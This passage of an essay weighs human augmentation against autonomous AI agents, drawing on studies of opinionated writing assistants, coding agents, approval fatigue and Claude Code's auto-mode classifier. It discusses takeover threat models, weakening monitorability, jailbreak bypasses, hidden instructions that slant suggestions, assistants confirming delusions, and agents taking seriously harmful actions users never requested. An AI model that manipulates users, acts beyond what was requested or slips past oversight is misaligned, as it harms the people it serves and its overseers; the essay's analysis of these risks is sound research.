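Relying on people also slows decisions, but not their consequences. A person might take a month to decide to release a computer virus that then spreads in an afternoon. Designers can keep the delay where it is most valuable by requiring a human decision before any irreversible step and letting the machine run freely elsewhere. This doesn't help when the harm is already under way, as in a cyberattack, where a slow defender makes it worse.

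Slowness also gives people time to read a model's steps, but this helps only if those steps reflect how the model reached its answer. In December, AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that allow people to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected.

A person who does part of the work can also check the source material instead of the reasoning. The doctor doesn't need an honest account of why an assistant counted 340 patients in a trial if she can open the paper and count them. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, quotations from sources at first helped people in much the same way. This kind of checking works for facts that someone can look up, but much less well for a judgement such as which of two trials is more trustworthy. It also takes time, so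 an approver with 36 seconds can't do much of it.

### What if the people are the danger?

All of this assumes that the person is a safeguard. One commenter on *Cyborgism* worried instead that people with unlimited power tend to go "kind of crazy". Those people would then need guardrails, which the commenter thought was a harder form of the alignment problem.

Misuse is the most immediate form of the worry, and here the second premise weakens the conclusion. An assistant refuses to help with a crime because its training gave it something like values of its own. A pure base model has no such values, so it may continue a harmful text as readily as any other. The outcome therefore depends more on who the person is when that person supplies more of the goals.

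Refusals are an imperfect barrier in practice. In December 2025 the UK government reported that AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general way around a model's safety rules, roughly forty times longer than the minutes an earlier generation had taken. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. Autonomous agents add a different risk because they can do the difficult parts of a crime for someone who lacks the skill, while a tool that needs an expert at every step is less useful to that person.

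Well-meaning people can also do more damage with better tools. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on raising human intelligence by biological means, compares this to a three-year-old suddenly gaining an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. This is one of the possible objections the essay collects, not all of which its author endorses. A commenter supported it by observing that millions of people have IQs above 145 and almost none work on the dangers of AI. This is weak evidence, since some of those people may have considered the dangers and been unconvinced.

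The comparison fits software less closely than biology, because designers can build tools to improve judgement as well as to increase output. A program that warns the doctor when two trials share patients makes her more careful. A program that drafts ten reviews in the time she used to spend on one will repeat any mistaken belief of hers ten times. Both count as augmentation, so accepting the general case for augmentation doesn't guarantee that people will get the first kind.

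The gravest danger from people is that a small group uses AI to seize power, which Forethought treats as a serious risk alongside takeover by AI itself. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse an order. If AI systems do those jobs, a would-be dictator has fewer people to persuade. This is mainly an argument against autonomous agents, because a government whose staff all use excellent tools still depends on its staff. Augmentation makes a seizure of power easier mostly when a few people have much better tools than everyone else for planning, persuading or breaking into computers.

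Defenders of augmentation reply that many people will have these tools and will check each other. Some evidence suggests that leads are short. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A narrow gap makes it harder for one group to stay far ahead, but it also means that criminals can sooner get a capable model whose safeguards nobody can enforce. And if most users rely on the same few models, they may make the same mistakes, so having many users doesn't guarantee independent judgment.

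A second reply is that societies already know how to restrain people. Courts, elections, professional bodies and rival factions all depend on the fact that people fear punishment, care about their reputations and need allies. It isn't obvious that any of this would work on an AI system. *HIA and X-risk part 2* questions whether it would work on people far more intelligent than those who set up the institutions, because officials might be unable to tell when such people were mistaken or lying. That worry applies only partly to people with tools. A court can take away a tool, which it can't do with a gene, and investigators can use the same tools, although they will be at a disadvantage if they get them two years late.

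The third reply is that augmentation changes society gradually, so people have time to notice problems and respond. This reply is plausible when the worry is a sudden seizure of power, which is harder if no one's abilities jump far ahead. It doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that people could lose control through changes too small to provoke a response.

### The two approaches on the same harms

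Comparing augmentation with autonomy on each harm gives a less uniform picture than the five premises suggest:

| Harm | With autonomous agents | With augmentation | Augmentation's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursues goals of its own | It can act on them over many steps | A person's choices interrupt it | Holds if people really choose; vanishes if they approve everything |
| Ordinary mistakes | They can go unnoticed and spread quickly | A person may catch them or add new ones | Holds where people catch more than they add; reverses where AI alone is more accurate |
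| Misuse | Agents supply missing skill, but may refuse | The user needs skill, but a base model may not refuse | Holds against unskilled users; can reverse against skilled ones |
| Seizure of power by a few people | Agents replace staff who might disobey | The group still needs many people | Holds if many people have the tools; can reverse if only a few do |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Institutions need people less | Institutions still need people's work | Holds while that work matters; vanishes when it becomes a formality |

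In the kidney trial, GPT-5 alone outperformed the doctors who worked with it, an example of how keeping people involved can increase ordinary mistakes. If that result held in a clinic, relying on the doctor's judgement would cause some harm. A hospital might accept that harm in exchange for protection against rarer and much larger ones, but patients would suffer it in the meantime.

How to weigh the human dangers depends on how bad a human takeover would be compared with an AI takeover. Count the loss from an AI takeover as 1 and the loss from a human takeover as r. Suppose that with autonomous agents the chance of an AI takeover is 10 per cent and the chance of a human one is 2 per cent. Suppose also, to make things difficult for augmentation, that it lowers the first chance to 3 per cent but raises the second to 5. The expected losses are:

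Autonomous agents: 0.10 + 0.02r

Augmentation: 0.03 + 0.05r

Augmentation is safer as long as r is below 0.07 / 0.03, or about 2.3. Someone who agrees with Davidson that a human takeover would be the worse of the two could therefore still choose augmentation, as long as they think it would be less than about 2.3 times as bad.

If people instead approve most of what the AI proposes without checking it, so that the chance of an AI takeover falls only to 8 per cent, the limit on r drops to 0.02 / 0.03, or about 0.7. Augmentation is then the more dangerous choice even for someone who thinks the two takeovers equally bad. These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but in this example less careful checking alone is enough to reverse the answer.

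## Who is deciding when AI supplies the options?

Someone who checks everything carefully can still lose control if the AI determines what there is to check. In *Cyborgism*, Kees and janus dealt with this worry mostly by defining a cyborg as a combination of person and model in which "the human is the only one steering".

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, commented that nobody can tell whether this is so, and considered this the most fundamental objection. Someone replied under the post that the plan does need an answer to it. Another commenter liked the proposal but thought the claim about steering was false unless qualified, because some steering also happens while the model is writing.

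Janus gives an example from a story they were generating with GPT-3, in which a character explained that people weave reality in a "Loom Space". Janus branched the story and had another character ask about it, and one continuation turned into an operating manual for a "Loom of Time". The manual put into words an idea that janus had been struggling with, and they went on to build Loom. Janus wrote that they could steer the text anywhere without typing a word, but could control only so much at once. They had selected for a revelation about their puzzle and had not expected a manual.

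### Four tests of control

Suppose the doctor has read her stroke trials and asks an AI assistant for five drafts of the conclusion. All five recommend the drug, with different warnings and tones, and she picks the fourth. There are at least four ways to test whether she made the decision.

One test is whether she could have rejected all five options. She almost certainly could, since she can close the window and write her own. But nearly every writing tool passes this test, and a right to refuse means little an hour before a deadline, so the test is best used as a minimum requirement.

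A more demanding test is whether the result would change if her goals did. She might decide that survival matters less to her than avoiding severe disability, and ask again with that goal. The evidence might support the drug on either goal, but if the new goal ought to change the answer and the drafts still recommend the drug for the same reasons, her goals aren't controlling the result. This is the most useful of the four tests because she can run it herself.

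She could also ask whether she would endorse the influence if she saw it. Suppose someone points out that every draft leaves out the two trials in patients over eighty. The influence seems harmless if she says she would have left them out too, but not if she is annoyed. The drafts may already have changed her mind about those trials, so this test works better if she writes down beforehand what she would object to.

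The last test is whether she set the question. She asked whether the drug reduces disability. If the drafts mostly discuss whether it is safe, and she spends the afternoon choosing between views on safety, the assistant has replaced her question with a related one. She could therefore pass the first test easily and fail the other three without noticing.

### How much does a choice contribute?

Janus described their contribution to a text as "bits of selection", and bits offer a way to measure it. Choosing one of N equally likely options supplies:

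log₂ N bits

For five continuations, that is at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A predictable choice supplies less. Someone who takes the first continuation 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time supplies only about 1.1 bits. Offering more continuations at once helps little, since choosing one of a hundred supplies at most 6.6 bits. Choosing repeatedly helps more, since ten rounds of five continuations supply up to 23 bits, enough to pick out one path among nearly ten million.

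The assistant's share can easily be larger. If there were ten reasonable conclusions to the review and the assistant showed five, it chose one of 252 possible sets, which is about 8 bits of information. By this measure, the assistant contributed more than three times as much as the doctor.

But the number of bits the doctor supplied doesn't show how much control she had. A judge who reads thousands of pages of other people's arguments and answers "guilty" or "not guilty" supplies at most one bit, but still decides the case. If the doctor picked a draft by drawing lots, she would supply the full 2.3 bits, but none of them would reflect her goals. Bits measure how far a choice narrows the possibilities, regardless of how much those possibilities matter to anyone. All 2.3 bits of her actual choice went to tone and warnings, because the drafts did not differ on whether to recommend the drug.

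### Could the tool be part of the thinker?

The dispute assumes a clear line between the person and the tool. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a reliable tool can be part of a person's mind. In their example, a man called Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful facts in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers held that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believes that the museum is at that address even before he looks. Their conditions were that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. They also included the condition that he had consciously endorsed each entry at some point, but were less sure that this was necessary.

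Kees and janus hoped for something similar. They imagined tuning a model to one person's thinking until it became an extension of that person's mind, and even connecting people by having them share their models. On this view, when the model influences the doctor, one part of her mind is influencing another.

Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that being connected to someone's thinking doesn't make a thing part of it. Language models raise a more specific problem, because they produce sentences their users have never endorsed, while Otto's notebook returns only what he put in. A model can also meet the condition of automatic trust only if the user stops checking it. The habit that makes a notebook part of Otto's mind is therefore risky with a tool that has tendencies of its own, which developers can change in an update. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*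 (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar concern from a workshop of researchers, that people who hand over parts of their thinking become vulnerable to manipulation through developers' design choices.

Even if the model were part of the doctor's mind, that would not settle who is in control. People have habits and compulsions in their own minds that they would rather not act on. The same four tests would apply to a model wherever philosophers draw the boundary of the mind.

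### Experiments with slanted suggestions

Several experiments have tested what happens when an AI's suggestions favour one side. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without AI suggestions. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused for about a second and a half. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favourable to social media for half of these people and critical of it for the other half.

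People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its side. Their opinions also shifted slightly, by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, against 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The survey came soon after the writing, so nobody knows how long the shifts lasted.

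Laziness explains only part of this. People wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from the assistant. The effect on the writing was larger among those who hurried, but still clear among those who took four to six minutes. The suggestions were slanted, but only 10 per cent of people who already agreed with the assistant, and 30 per cent of those who disagreed, called them unbalanced.

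At first, GPT-3's suggestions tended to shift toward the writer's opinion when the writer argued strongly against the view it had been instructed to promote. Jakesch and colleagues had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to keep the suggestions consistent with that view. So an ordinary model may do fairly well on the test of changing goals, but whoever controls its instructions can make it fail without the user seeing any difference.

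Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, later led a larger study of more than 2,500 people, using questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, including people who had accepted none of the suggested text. Naaman told Scientific American (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*) that warnings did not help, whether they came before or after the writing. The result strengthens the first finding, though no independent team has repeated it yet.

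In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) replayed writing sessions to 19 participants and asked what they had been thinking, to find out how AI suggestions affect people who don't accept them. Typically, a sentence had appeared when they paused to think, and they had started considering whether they agreed with it instead of asking what they themselves thought. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news and harassment, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Others rejected the assistant's points and then spent their time arguing against them. Nearly all felt in control because they could always change the text.

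Bhat and colleagues then re-analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of covering it, which would raise a 20 per cent chance to about 50 per cent. When only the words people wrote themselves were counted, the odds rose by a factor of 1.65, which would raise the same 20 per cent to 29. Some of this association must come from the writers' influence on the suggestions, since a model that continues a text about addiction will naturally suggest more about addiction. But the assistants were assigned at random, and the two groups wrote about clearly different topics. The writers could judge each suggestion, but they did not choose which ideas were suggested.

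People can change their minds after talking to an AI and still be in control. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59 per cent of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31 per cent after a balanced one. The study had only 83 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain. The participants knew they were in an argument. Someone who changes their mind after hearing an open case against their view could well endorse that influence, but it is harder to endorse an influence that most people never notice.

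### What people hand over to Claude

Outside experiments, users often ask for the influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely reveal someone's values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

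Severe cases were rare. In the most common kind, Claude might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. This kind appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, which would be 76,000 a day if there were a hundred million conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

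Some users had Claude script their romantic messages over fifty or a hundred exchanges, down to the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. They apparently sent the messages almost unchanged. A few later expressed regrets such as "it wasn't me", which amounts to failing the test of endorsement after the fact. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018 per cent of conversations that someone had acted against their own values. They regard this as a lower bound, because people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them, so looking for regret would reveal only some of the harm.

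Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. A developer that trains its assistant on such ratings could make the problem worse without intending to, although some people may simply want to defer. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with this potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers could not establish why. The AI's severity ratings are approximate, because they fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time but the scale has only four levels.

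Sharma and colleagues conclude that people will probably have to compete with human-AI teams before they have to compete with autonomous agents. They also conclude that if these teams win because they are more efficient, and their work doesn't reflect the values of the people in them, society could drift away from human values even though every team includes a person.

### Changing what people see

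The form of the options matters as well as their content. Earlier research summarised in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) found that paragraph-length suggestions sway opinions more than short ones. A single polished suggestion also tends to become the default, as one of Bhat and colleagues' participants said. The direction of the influence depends on who chooses the options. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people chose traits for male and female characters while seeing an AI's recommendations. Their choices became more stereotyped when the recommendations fitted stereotypes and less so when the recommendations challenged them.

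People give especially little scrutiny to an option that matches what they already think. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in 33 per cent of cases where the AI disagreed and in 0.3 per cent where it agreed. An assistant that shares a doctor's mistake will therefore hardly ever prompt her to find it.

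Some designs aim to have the writer do more of the writing. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) recommends limiting each suggestion to about a sentence. Writers in that study still took 28 to 30 per cent of their text from the AI and felt less ownership of it. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes interfaces that get people to write more before the AI writes anything, and 24 of 30 participants appreciated the extra suggestions. But feeling ownership may not show who is deciding. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control even when the suggestions had changed what they wrote about. A better measure is whether people can tell good suggestions from bad. Researchers can test this by mixing flawed suggestions with sound ones, as in *Think Before You Accept* (2026), where some students had to justify every acceptance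 or rejection in writing.

Bhat and colleagues propose showing several suggestions instead of one, and moving any that might change the writer's direction to a sidebar. Suggestions would appear at the cursor only once that direction was clear. They have not tested these ideas, but the reasoning is good, because each would give people more time to think before they react. For the doctor, the most valuable alternative would be a draft that argues against the drug, because she would then be choosing whether to recommend it.

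Naaman writes down his thoughts before he turns to AI, so that he knows the idea began with him. This also gives a writer something to compare the final text with, but it may not be enough. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political statements, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each. An AI then wrote its own version from the rating, the reasons or the paragraph, and the participants had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Although they had their own words to compare it with, they changed the AI's version only 23 per cent of the time, usually very slightly. Many of the AI's paragraphs may have been accurate already.

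## How did programming move from suggested lines to autonomous agents?

Programmers have gone further than most writers in letting an AI produce the text. Their tools record much of what they accept, change and reject, so the shift is unusually well documented.

Suppose a programmer at the doctor's hospital has to write software that warns her when two trials share patients. In 2021 GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, previewed Copilot, which suggests how to finish the code a programmer is typing. When he starts a line that compares the trials' dates, Copilot shows the rest in grey, and he can accept it or keep typing. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he could also describe a problem in a chat window and copy the answer into his program.

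By early 2025 he could ask an agent for the whole comparison. It found the relevant files, edited them, ran tests and fixed its mistakes while he watched and approved its edits and commands. From May 2025 he could assign the task on GitHub and leave. The agent worked on a remote machine and returned a pull request, a set of proposed changes for someone to review before merging them into the main version. Since he no longer had to watch, he could run several agents at once and spend his day writing assignments and checking results.

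*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces much of this history and notes that the last stages overlap. A programmer can supervise Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex step by step, or let either work alone.

### Faster, slower, then hard to measure

The best-known early result comes from Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. They hired 95 freelancers to write a small web server and paid more to those who finished sooner. Among those who finished, people with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and people without it took 161, a difference of 55.8 per cent (95% confidence interval 21 to 89).

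The conditions suited Copilot. The task was small and standard, the code only had to pass 12 automatic tests, and nobody measured the code's quality. Most of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. Later studies of broader groups all found smaller gains, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026). The largest peer-reviewed field experiment found a gain about half as large.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested a much harder case. They work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen programmers chose 246 real tasks in large projects that they had worked on for five years on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time. Tasks with AI took 19 per cent longer,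 yet afterwards the programmers still believed that it had saved them 20 per cent. (Peng and colleagues' freelancers had made the opposite mistake and underestimated their gain.)

Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more on writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. They also knew a lot about their projects that nobody had written down, so the AI couldn't use it. The result is weak evidence about new projects or unfamiliar code, where Becker and colleagues thought large gains were possible.

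METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten programmers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. 47 new participants took 4 per cent less time, with a plausible range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

By then many programmers did not want to work without AI, even on half their tasks and for pay, though the pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR therefore thinks the true time saving was probably larger than it measured. Participants who worked on something else while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

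Other methods give larger but less reliable figures. METR used transcripts from seven of its own technical staff in January 2026 to estimate that the tasks they did with Claude Code would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. It treats these figures as a rough upper limit, because people also use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped.

In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median worker reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because an agent can quickly build a chart that would have taken days by hand, even if the project hardly needed it. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains, possibly because they knew how badly programmers had judged their speed in 2025.

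### More code, but not much more software

In June 2025 a software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers until April 2026, when pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times their earlier level. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone, and estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.46.

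The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. When people adopted AI, output rose by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022 and by 12 per cent in older ones, though the smaller rise could be chance. This fits the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found in large, mature projects. The size of the effect is uncertain because the company was a favourable case, with no limits on AI spending, and its developers chose when to start using AI.

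Most of the gain came after months of use. He and colleagues could not tell whether this was because people learned to work with the tools or because the tools improved. Demirer and colleagues have some evidence that better tools played a part. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5. Early users of Copilot, whose underlying model stayed the same, showed no such rise.

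Demirer and colleagues also measured how much of the extra code becomes finished software. They matched more than 100,000 GitHub users who adopted AI tools with similarly active users from a year earlier. The table shows output after adoption as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools.

| Output | With autocomplete | With autocomplete and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3 | 17.3 |
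| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Their explanation is that each stage combines the output of the stage before with human work, such as reviewing, coordinating and designing. If output at one stage rises by a factor A while the human work at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor of:

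[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage rise in the next stage's output when its input from the stage before rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily that extra input can replace human work. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21 per cent, and multiplying the code by ten raises it by 26 per cent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by no more than 26 per cent, because human work would then limit output.

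The formula doesn't account for the fact that people can shift the hours they save to later stages. The estimates may also partly reflect enthusiasm for a new tool. Programmers who adopted Docker, which doesn't use AI, were still making 23 per cent more commits months later. That increase is far too small to explain the rise in commits among agent users, but a similar effect could explain part of the much smaller rise in releases.

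Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months did not increase. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

### Who checks the extra code?

At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from 39 to 21 per cent, while people continued to approve about half of pull requests without comment.

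The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but this measure would not detect a fault that appears a year later, or a program that nobody at the company understands any more.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in public AI projects on GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but less than 30 per cent of pull requests from people classed as "fleet operators" of agents. Agents explain only part of this difference, because only about 50 per cent of these people's work was reviewed in early 2024, before agents were in use.

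### Who makes the decisions?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each as the user's or Claude's. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Claude took around ten actions per prompt on average.

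These percentages count every decision equally, although one choice about how to store patients' records may matter more than ten about the warning screen. Some of the users' planning decisions were choices from a list Claude drew up. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude most often stopped work to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 per cent of stops. The 400,000 sessions also exclude automated runs with no user present, where people presumably make fewer of the decisions.

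Good planning seems to depend more on knowing the subject than on knowing how to program. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a confirmed success rate of 34 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for people in other jobs. Across all sessions, the rate was 15 per cent for people who seemed new to the task and 28 to 33 per cent for those who seemed intermediate or better. The doctor might therefore direct an agent nearly as well as the hospital's programmer, since she knows what it means for two trials to share patients. However, a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so users may have looked more expert because their sessions went well.

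People also supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without asking for any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5 to 9 per cent. They interrupted most often to correct it or supply missing technical information. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but users also have more to interrupt when the agent never pauses for approval, so the higher rate doesn't prove that they were paying closer attention.

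### When automatic approval became the default

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before taking actions such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automatic classifier would decide instead on most individual and team plans. Actions it judges safe go ahead. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for another way or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row Claude Code returns to asking for approval. For most commands, this moves Claude Code from level 5 to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

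Anthropic's first argument for the change was that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because nearly all the commands may have been safe. It is more telling that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them. People evidently do refuse when they are judging whether Claude has understood what they want. They can judge that from what they already know, whereas a single command in the middle of a long task may mean little to them.

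Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers in a specially built environment. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

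The two checks also complemented each other very little. The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed. Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 per cent to only 89.6 per cent, while interrupting someone dozens of times.

The gap might be smaller in ordinary work, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier would have stopped safe ones. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when people use it for longer tasks. It reports that business users who adopted auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests.

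Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The programmer Simon Willison, who has no stake in the product, pointed out that the classifier still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, but agreed that it was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. Cursor, which makes a rival programming tool, has a similar check that blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it examines. Only about 7 per cent of chats with the check on interrupt the user.

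The evidence supports replacing routine approvals, but not removing people from every decision. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's high-stakes changes to live systems. In October it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps, whose users may be less able than programmers to recognise a harmful action.

### What is left for the programmer

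Programmers who use agents now write much less of their code by hand. At the company studied by He and colleagues, about 90 per cent of pull requests were labelled as AI-written by April 2026. Programmers are also ceasing to approve the agent's individual commands, with good reason, because they did it badly and their knowledge of the project rarely helped.

Programmers have kept more control over what to build, which plan to accept and when to release the result. These decisions depend on facts about people that an agent can't find in the code. For example, the doctor may prefer ten false warnings to one missed pair of trials, and someone has to ask her to find out. As agents do more of the work between these decisions, each decision determines more of the result.

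A programmer's knowledge of the project is useful when reviewing finished code. For example, someone who remembers that a hospital numbers its patients in two ways may notice a mistake that every test misses. People gave up much of this reviewing because they could not keep pace with the agents, and they did so before researchers had properly compared automated reviewers with human ones.

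## What pushes people out of the work as AI gets faster and better?

Four pressures push people out of work they share with AI. They may be too slow, they may be less accurate than the machine, they may cost more than their contribution is worth, or their employer's competitors may manage without people like them. Programmers, for example, stopped reviewing much of their agents' code because they could not keep up with it. A remedy for one pressure may do nothing about the others. Training a doctor to judge clinical trials more accurately doesn't make her faster.

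### The slow part of the job

Suppose a review of stroke trials takes 100 hours. The doctor spends 20 of them on decisions she wants to keep, and could hand the other 80 to an AI. If the AI works 50 times faster than she does, its part takes 1.6 hours and the whole review takes 21.6, so the job goes about 4.6 times as fast. In general, if people do a share h of the work at their old pace and AI does the rest k times faster, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of:

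1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

However fast the AI becomes, the speed-up can never exceed 1/h, which here is 5.

| Speed of AI on its part | Doctor keeps 20 hours | Doctor keeps 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| 50 times | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| 500 times | 5.0 | 9.8 |

Once the AI is 50 times faster, the doctor's decisions take up 93 per cent of the time, although her work has not changed. Making the AI another ten times faster would hardly help, but halving her hours would nearly double the speed. Anyone who wants the reviews sooner will therefore look for savings in her part.

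*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Agents spent 80 per cent of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). Infinitely fast agents would therefore shorten these sessions by only a fifth, while people who answered instantly would make them five times as fast. Waiting isn't necessarily a waste, since someone who runs several agents has to leave some of them idle. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that Wilmers and colleagues' study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

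Hochstein also cites the study's estimates of how long people would need just to read what their agents write in a week. Legal and policy staff would need 26 hours, and engineers and researchers would need 424, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

### Accuracy and cost

When the AI is much stronger, a person's involvement can make the result worse, as happened in fast chess and in the model of the doctor who double-counts trials. But an employer may remove people well before that point, because it has to pay them. A check is worth paying for when:

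cost of the check < chance that it prevents a mistake × cost of the mistake

If a doctor's check of an AI's work costs a hospital $80 and a mistake costs it $2,000, the check has to prevent a mistake in more than 4 per cent of cases to save money. Suppose the AI gets 10 per cent of cases wrong and the doctor catches every error. Each check then saves $200 on average. If the AI improves until it gets only 1 per cent wrong, each check saves $20 and still costs $80. The doctor still catches every error, so the team makes fewer mistakes than the AI alone, but the hospital loses money by employing her to check. Whether the check is worth $80 also depends on whose losses count, since a mistake that costs the hospital $2,000 may cost the patient far more.

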